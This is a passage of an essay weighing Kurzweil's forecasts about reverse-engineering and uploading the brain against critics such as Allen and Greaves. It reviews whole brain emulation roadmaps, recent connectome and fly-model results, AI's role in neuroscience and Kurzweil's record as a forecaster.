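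The neurologist Steven Novella took a position between Kurzweil and Myers. In *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity*, Novella (2010) noted that both men agreed nobody can reverse-engineer the brain from the genome. He thought Kurzweil described the broad course of technological progress fairly well, but applied the pattern too widely and picked favourable examples. Any particular technology meets unpredictable obstacles and breakthroughs. Novella also thought that neuroscientists were finding more complexity as they learned more, a point similar to the complexity brake that Allen described a year later. He found faults in Myers's criticism as well.

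Much of the dispute comes from two meanings of "design". Kurzweil is right that the design is short if the word means the inherited instructions, but Myers is right that most of it is not in the genome if the word means the finished arrangement of neurons and synapses. Allen and Greaves, who wrote that evolution and the environment had both refined each circuit, are right in the same sense as Myers. Kurzweil's figure limits how much evolution can have contributed through the genes, but not how much the environment can have added, and he concedes that learning adds a great deal of information.

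The genome argument gives some reason to expect that the brain works on a manageable number of general principles. It is a much weaker guide to how long researchers will take to find them, because short instructions can produce behaviour that is very hard to understand. John Conway's Game of Life, in which squares on a grid switch on and off, has only a few rules, yet no general method can predict what every starting pattern will eventually do. The instructions for growing a brain are far longer, and cells carry them out through chemistry that researchers only partly understand.

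Some parts of the brain may also be less repetitive than others. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the Al Fin blog, warns against treating the cerebellum as a guide to the complexity of the cerebrum, the much larger part of the brain that handles language and planning. If the cerebrum is less repetitive, researchers will have more separate patterns to work out.

The genome argument is almost irrelevant to uploading, because an upload has to reproduce an adult's memories and skills, which come from decades of experience. Kurzweil estimates that describing an adult brain takes about a billion times as much information as the genome contains. This agrees with his allowance of 10¹⁸ bits for an upload, which is one to four billion times the size of the compressed genome.

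### Copying a brain without understanding all of it

Kurzweil, Allen and Greaves all expect people to understand the brain before copying it. Lincoln Cannon, a writer on transhumanism, rejected this assumption during the debate, arguing in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* (2011) that scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand.

Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, researchers at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had already worked out this position in detail in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008). Their central hypothesis is that to emulate a brain, the builders would need a database of its low-level structure and the rules by which each small part changes from one moment to the next. They would not need to know what a region is for or how it produces thought. Similarly, a programmer can run an old computer's software on a new machine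 by reproducing how the old processor handles each instruction, without knowing what the software does.

This works only if there is a level of detail at which a model can produce the brain's higher-level behaviour without tracking everything below it. The parts at that level must also be simple enough for scientists to describe accurately, and computers must be powerful enough to run the model. Modelling individual molecules requires an enormous amount of simple information, such as each molecule's type and position. Modelling at a higher level requires less information, but it is harder to obtain because it concerns what the brain is computing.

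Sandberg and Bostrom estimated the computing for each level. They also estimated when a million dollars would buy it if computers kept improving at their historical rate:

| What the model tracks | Operations per second | Year when a million dollars would buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 2008 |
| Signals of individual neurons | 10¹⁸ | 2019 |
| Electrical state of each part of a neuron | 10²² | 2033 |
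| Concentrations of neurotransmitters and other small molecules | 10²⁵ | 2044 |
| Concentrations of proteins | 10²⁶ | 2048 |
| Behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | 2111 |

The experts at a workshop held for the project tended to think that a successful emulation would have to track the signals of individual neurons, and perhaps also their electrical states and chemical concentrations. These levels of detail require from 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second. Kurzweil's figure for uploading, 10¹⁹ calculations per second, is near the bottom of that range. If the brain's chemistry matters enough to require 10²⁵, his figure is a million times too low, which would mean a delay of about 20 years at one doubling a year.

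The scanning would also be very different from Kurzweil's. Sandberg and Bostrom considered it most practical to preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices and image them with electron microscopes. Software would then trace the neurons from slice to slice and identify the synapses. Laboratories were already doing this with small pieces of tissue in 2008, so the main task was to make the process faster and more reliable, whereas nobody had built the kind of nanobot Kurzweil needs.

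Sandberg later turned the roadmap into a model that simulates many possible futures, each with different assumptions about funding, scanning, neuroscience and the level of detail an emulation needs. *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014) finds a significant chance of success before 2064 if emulation is feasible. The early successes mostly occur in futures where a less detailed emulation is enough, while the later ones are more likely to be delayed by a lack of computing power. The model cannot show which of its assumptions are true, but it shows how much the date depends on the level of detail needed, which nobody knows yet.

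### The points in dispute

The two sides disagree less than it first appears about whether copying a brain requires understanding it. Sandberg and Bostrom's approach doesn't require a theory of thought, but it does require accurate rules for every type of neuron and synapse, and Allen and Greaves reply that scientists know too few of these rules. The builders would also need to know something about how a healthy brain behaves to tell whether the emulation was working. A small animal would make a good test. If researchers built a model from a complete map of its neurons and the known rules for each type, and the model behaved like the animal, that would be strong evidence against Allen and Greaves's view.

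Kurzweil and his critics also disagree about whether understanding grows with data and computing. Kurzweil thinks that models follow soon after the data, and he often cites the sequencing of the human genome as a precedent for exponential progress. Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* uses the same project against him. It quotes a news report that the genome had not produced the expected wealth of new drugs, and that some experts thought it had temporarily slowed the drug industry with too much information. Sequencing did speed up as Kurzweil describes, but sequencing only produces data. The medical results, which depended on knowing what the genes do, came much more slowly. An emulation would have less of this problem, because its builders could use the data without fully interpreting it.

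Kurzweil's scanning method relies on nanobots, and Allen and Greaves doubted that anyone was close to knowing whether such scanning is possible. Scanning a preserved brain in slices avoids the nanobots, but the person has to be dead first, and preserved tissue does not show neurons firing. Researchers would have to infer each synapse's strength from its appearance, using what they had learned from living cells. A copy made after the original has died would also be somebody else, by the reasoning in Kurzweil's own essay on identity.

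## What has happened since 2005 on the points in dispute

Kurzweil's critics mostly accepted that computers would keep improving, and computers have improved, though more slowly than he assumed. In his 2024 book, Kurzweil reports that computing per dollar rose 11,200-fold from 2005 to 2023. That is about 13.5 doublings in 18 years, or one roughly every 16 months. Doubling every year would have produced a gain of about 262,000-fold, more than 20 times as large.

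Multiplying the 10⁹ cps of a thousand-dollar computer in 2005 by 11,200 gives about 10¹³ cps in 2023, the year the curve in Kurzweil's appendix reaches 10¹⁶. This comparison is rough, and the real gap may be smaller, because the newer data track the best value on the market each year rather than a typical personal computer. At one doubling every 16 months, a thousand dollars would buy 10¹⁹ cps, his figure for uploading, in about 2050 instead of the early 2030s. But a laboratory with a million dollars could buy it in about 2036, so slower growth in computing would not by itself prevent a first upload by the early 2040s.

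In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) review developments since Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap. They find that memory and the speed of the links between chips limit simulations of mammal brains more than processing power does. They estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons takes about 10¹⁴ operations per second, which one high-end AI chip can supply, and one to two terabytes of memory, several times what such a chip holds. Scaling up by the number of neurons gives about 10¹⁷ operations per second for a human brain, which is between Kurzweil's figures for a functional simulation and for an upload. His estimates therefore still look reasonable if simplified neurons are good enough.

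### Scanning a living brain

Scanning has fallen much further behind. If a scanner could resolve one millimetre in 2005 and its resolution by volume had doubled every year, it would have reached about 10 micrometres by 2025, roughly the width of a neuron's cell body.

Iseult, an 11.7-tesla machine in France, is one of the most powerful MRI scanners for people. Its first images of living human brains, published in 2024, resolve 0.2 millimetres within each slice, but the slices are a millimetre thick. Each block of tissue in the image is therefore 25 times smaller than a one-millimetre cube, whereas Kurzweil's trend implied blocks about 500,000 times smaller by that year. The improvement amounts to fewer than five doublings in 19 years, and even that overstates the progress, because it compares an exceptional machine with an ordinary hospital scanner of 2005.

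Researchers can record much more detail if they open the skull. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the data rate of recordings from individual neurons has grown about a hundredfold since 2008, doubling every two and a half years. The largest recordings cover about a million neurons in a mouse, around 1 percent of its brain. These recordings use molecules that glow when a neuron is active, but the molecules usually respond too slowly to show each separate signal.

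By late 2025 nobody had recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons at once, even in a worm with only 300. Zanichelli and colleagues expect complete recordings of mammal brains to remain extremely difficult for the foreseeable future because of physical limits. This is a serious problem for Kurzweil's 2029 forecast, because he expected researchers to learn how the brain works by watching a whole human brain in action.

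He expected nanobots to get around these limits. In 2005 he predicted that full molecular nanotechnology, the ability to build machines atom by atom, would arrive in about 2025. Nobody has yet built a robot that can travel through the brain's capillaries and scan the neurons around them. The particles that Subsense is testing in mice have no computer and cannot steer themselves.

The closest thing to a nanobot may be a swimming robot that engineers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan described in December 2025. It has a sensor, a simple computer and a means of propulsion, but it measures about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres and gets its power from light. To fit through a capillary, its length and width would have to shrink by a factor of 25 to 40. At the rate of miniaturisation Kurzweil cites, a factor of four per decade, that would take until about 2050. It would also need another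 source of power, because little light reaches the inside of the brain.

### Mapping dead brains

Slicing and imaging dead brains, the approach Sandberg and Bostrom favoured, has progressed faster. Software traces the neurons in the images, and people correct its mistakes, a step called proofreading. This produces a connectome, a map of the neurons and their connections.

The first connectome, of the worm *C. elegans*, appeared in 1986 after 15 years of work. Researchers traced the neurons with coloured pens on printed images. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a connectome of an adult female fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes the largest map so far, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, with 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections.

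| Animal | Number of neurons | What researchers have mapped |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | The whole nervous system, in several individuals |
| Fruit fly | 166,000, including the nerve cord | The whole brain and nerve cord, in both sexes |
| Zebrafish larva | About 100,000 | The whole brain, with proofreading still under way |
| Mouse | About 70 million | A cubic millimetre of visual cortex, 0.2 percent of the brain |
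| Human | 86 billion | A cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007 percent of the brain |

The MICrONS project published the mouse sample in 2025. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, but software detected the synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. In the human sample, people had fully proofread 104 neurons out of about 16,000 cells.

A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons as the male fly, so mapping one would take 19 more doublings in map size. The largest proofread map had 25,000 neurons in 2020, and the record has doubled about every 2.2 years since. At that rate, it would reach a human brain in the late 2060s. Two data points are a weak basis for a trend, but even if the record doubled every year from now on, it wouldn't reach a human brain until 2045, after Kurzweil's new date for uploading.

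The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from $16,500 for the original worm map to about $100 for recent work on zebrafish, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. At $100 each, mapping the neurons of one human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. Human neurons are larger and more complex than those of a fish larva, so the cost with today's methods would probably be higher.

Most of this money would pay for proofreading. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading would cost $7–21 billion. Newer AI tools make far fewer errors, and Zanichelli and colleagues think these tools have already cut the cost of proofreading to about that of imaging, at least for samples of a cubic millimetre.

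Even if AI made proofreading free, imaging a human brain at the Wellcome Trust's rates would cost roughly $600–900 billion, because it has nearly 3,000 times the volume of a mouse brain. The images would fill more than two zettabytes (two billion terabytes) before compression. Costs will probably keep falling, and fewer than 500 people worldwide were working directly on brain emulation in 2025, so a large investment could speed up progress. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is a few decades away.

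### What the models can do

The fly connectome allows a direct test of Allen and Greaves's claim that a map is of little use without knowing how the parts work. In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the FlyWire map into a computer model of more than 127,000 neurons. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, gradually loses charge and fires when the total reaches a threshold. The number of synapses on the map sets each connection's strength, and the predicted neurotransmitter determines whether the connection excites or inhibits the next cell.

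The team fitted only one number, which scales the effect of every synapse. They chose it so that activating the fly's sugar sensors produced a realistic response in a neuron that extends the feeding tube. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, 91 percent of 164 predictions from the model, mostly about feeding and grooming, matched experiments on real flies.

That is strong evidence against the idea that every circuit needs its own theory before anyone can simulate it. But the team tested the model mainly on two circuits that neuroscientists already understood well, so its accuracy elsewhere is less certain. The model also leaves out direct electrical connections between neurons and most of the slower chemical signals that change how circuits behave. Unlike a living fly's neurons, its neurons stay silent until something stimulates them.

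In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected this model to a simulated body. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a virtual fly that follows taste cues to food, stops to clean dust off its antennae and then eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the program passes sensory signals from the body to the brain model and commands back to the body.

The demonstration is less impressive as an emulation than it looks. The brain model only sends a few signals, such as "turn" or "go forward", to separate controllers that work out how to move each leg, which the developers trained to imitate real flies. The signals come from a handful of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from a fly's brain to its body, and the developers set by hand how strongly some of them affect movement. The virtual fly can see, but what it sees has little effect on what it does,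 and it can't learn. Eon Systems itself warns that the result doesn't prove that structure alone is enough to reproduce a fly's behaviour.

Leaving out the nerve cord may also matter more than Kurzweil's relaxed view of the body suggests. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes a 2026 map of the fly nervous system in which local circuits throughout the system coordinate behaviour, rather than the brain controlling everything.

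The worm is better evidence for Allen and Greaves. Researchers have had its connectome for 40 years, but their models reproduce only a few behaviours, such as crawling in a realistic zigzag. One reason is that the connectome does not show every signal between neurons. Randi and colleagues activated neurons in the worm's head one at a time and measured the effect on others, covering 23,433 pairs. The signals often differed from what the connections predicted, and some travelled outside the synapses, through chemicals that spread between cells.

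There is less evidence for larger animals. A model of part of a zebrafish's brainstem correctly predicted how different groups of neurons respond to eye position. Researchers who simulate mouse cortex have to infer much of its wiring. Simulations at the scale of a human brain were mainly tests of whether computers could run them.

None of this yet tests uploading, which has to preserve an individual's particular traits. Even genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as a preference for turning left or right. Researchers have tested the fly models against behaviour that flies share, not against the habits of the fly whose brain they mapped. A zebrafish dataset that Januszewski and Jain describe may allow a better test, because it combines the brain activity and wiring of the same fish.

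### AI without reverse-engineering

AI has advanced much faster than Allen and Greaves expected. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that it was correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

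Claude and similar models learned from enormous amounts of text and from further training on tasks. Their artificial neurons were partly inspired by early ideas about real neurons, but nobody built these systems by scanning a brain and working out what each region does. *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, a short companion to the longer review, describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different from brains.

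This counts against Allen and Greaves's argument about AI because, at least in mathematics, software became much better before scientists understood human cognition. Kurzweil was much more accurate about when machines would do this kind of intellectual work.

But Kurzweil was wrong about how machines would advance, and that weakens his case on the brain. Their methods did not come from reverse-engineering the brain, so a machine that passes his Turing test by 2029 will not show that neuroscience is on schedule.

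AI also makes his test for an upload less convincing. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style and opinions well, but if asked about a childhood event that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably invent an answer. A faithful emulation would either have the memory or report that it was missing. A judge who didn't know the facts could not tell the difference, so a "Jane Smith" Turing test might pass a good imitation that wasn't made from her brain.

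### Whether AI lifts the complexity brake

Kurzweil's best remaining argument may be that AI can do the neuroscience. It already does some of it. In 2018 it took a person 11.2 hours on average to reconstruct one fly neuron. FlyWire reduced this to 19 minutes by having software trace the neurons first. Januszewski and Jain report that adding artificial examples of neurons to the training data has since made their tracing system faster and more accurate, although verifying and labelling a fly brain still takes years of human work.

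Better maps can also make later research easier, the opposite of what Allen and Greaves predicted. Without a map, researchers would have to test about 20 billion pairs of neurons to learn how every neuron in a fly's brain affects every other. Pospisil and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that only about 0.01 percent of these pairs have a synapse between them. If the neurons in the other pairs have little direct effect on each other, about two million tests would be enough. The worm's signals outside synapses are a reason to doubt that assumption, but a map could greatly reduce the number of tests even if the assumption is only partly true.

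Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI in Science* that as AI speeds up computational work, the bottleneck moves to physical experiments and validation. They surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported that AI saves them nearly seven hours a week on average, but also that they have a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and spend a lot of time checking what AI produces. The survey covers science in general, but neuroscience seems especially likely to have this problem because so much of it depends on living tissue.

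Dozens of people compiled the proof of the Riemann hypothesis within about a day, and several independent programs checked it. Researchers have no comparable way to check a theory of how a brain region stores memories. They have to record from neurons, switch some of them on or off, and see whether the animal behaves as the theory predicts. AI can suggest better experiments and extract more from each one, but it can't yet provide measurements that nobody has made.

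Zanichelli and colleagues say that a lack of data severely limits current brain models. Recordings and connectomes from the same animal are extremely rare, and without a connectome, many different models often fit the recordings equally well. So AI probably weakens the complexity brake on analysis much more than on experiments. That could change if AI also leads to much better instruments or automated laboratories, which is roughly what would follow from Kurzweil's thesis.

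### Kurzweil's record as a forecaster

Kurzweil often cites his record as a reason to trust his forecasts. In a 2010 review of the predictions he had made for 2009, he counted 127 of 147 (86 percent) as correct.

Independent assessors gave him a much lower score. Stuart Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013) divided the predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to rate them on a five-point scale from true to false. They rated 42 percent as true or weakly true and 46 percent as false or weakly false, and could not decide on the rest. A second group rated 30 percent as true or weakly true and 57 percent as false or weakly false. Armstrong still considered Kurzweil an acceptable forecaster, because many predictions were specific enough that guessing would have done worse, but thought he judged his own accuracy very poorly.

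Armstrong later did the same for the book's predictions for 2019, with 34 volunteers rating 105 statements. This time, more than half the ratings were "false" and only about a quarter were "true" or "weakly true". Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, volunteers had to ignore how specific or trivial a prediction was, so an obvious one such as "people will breathe oxygen" would have counted as a success. They also had to ignore the effects of COVID-19, which made some predictions about remote work and teaching come true a year late.

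These percentages depend heavily on how the assessor divides the text into predictions. Several predictions may be right or wrong together, for example because they rely on the same improvement in chips, and an easy prediction counts as much as a bold one. This may explain part of the gap between Kurzweil's score and Armstrong's, but it seems unlikely to explain all of it.

The scores are of very little help in judging Kurzweil's predictions about uploading. Few of the scored predictions concerned the brain. One was that people would fully recognise that the brain has many specialised regions, which was so close to common knowledge that the 2019 volunteers chose "cannot decide" for it more often than for any other prediction. More usefully, a reader of Armstrong's first assessment observed that Kurzweil tended to do well on software and to overestimate how much hardware and biology would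 change. Uploading depends on all three, and he was predicting it more than 30 years ahead and relying on an instrument that nobody had built.
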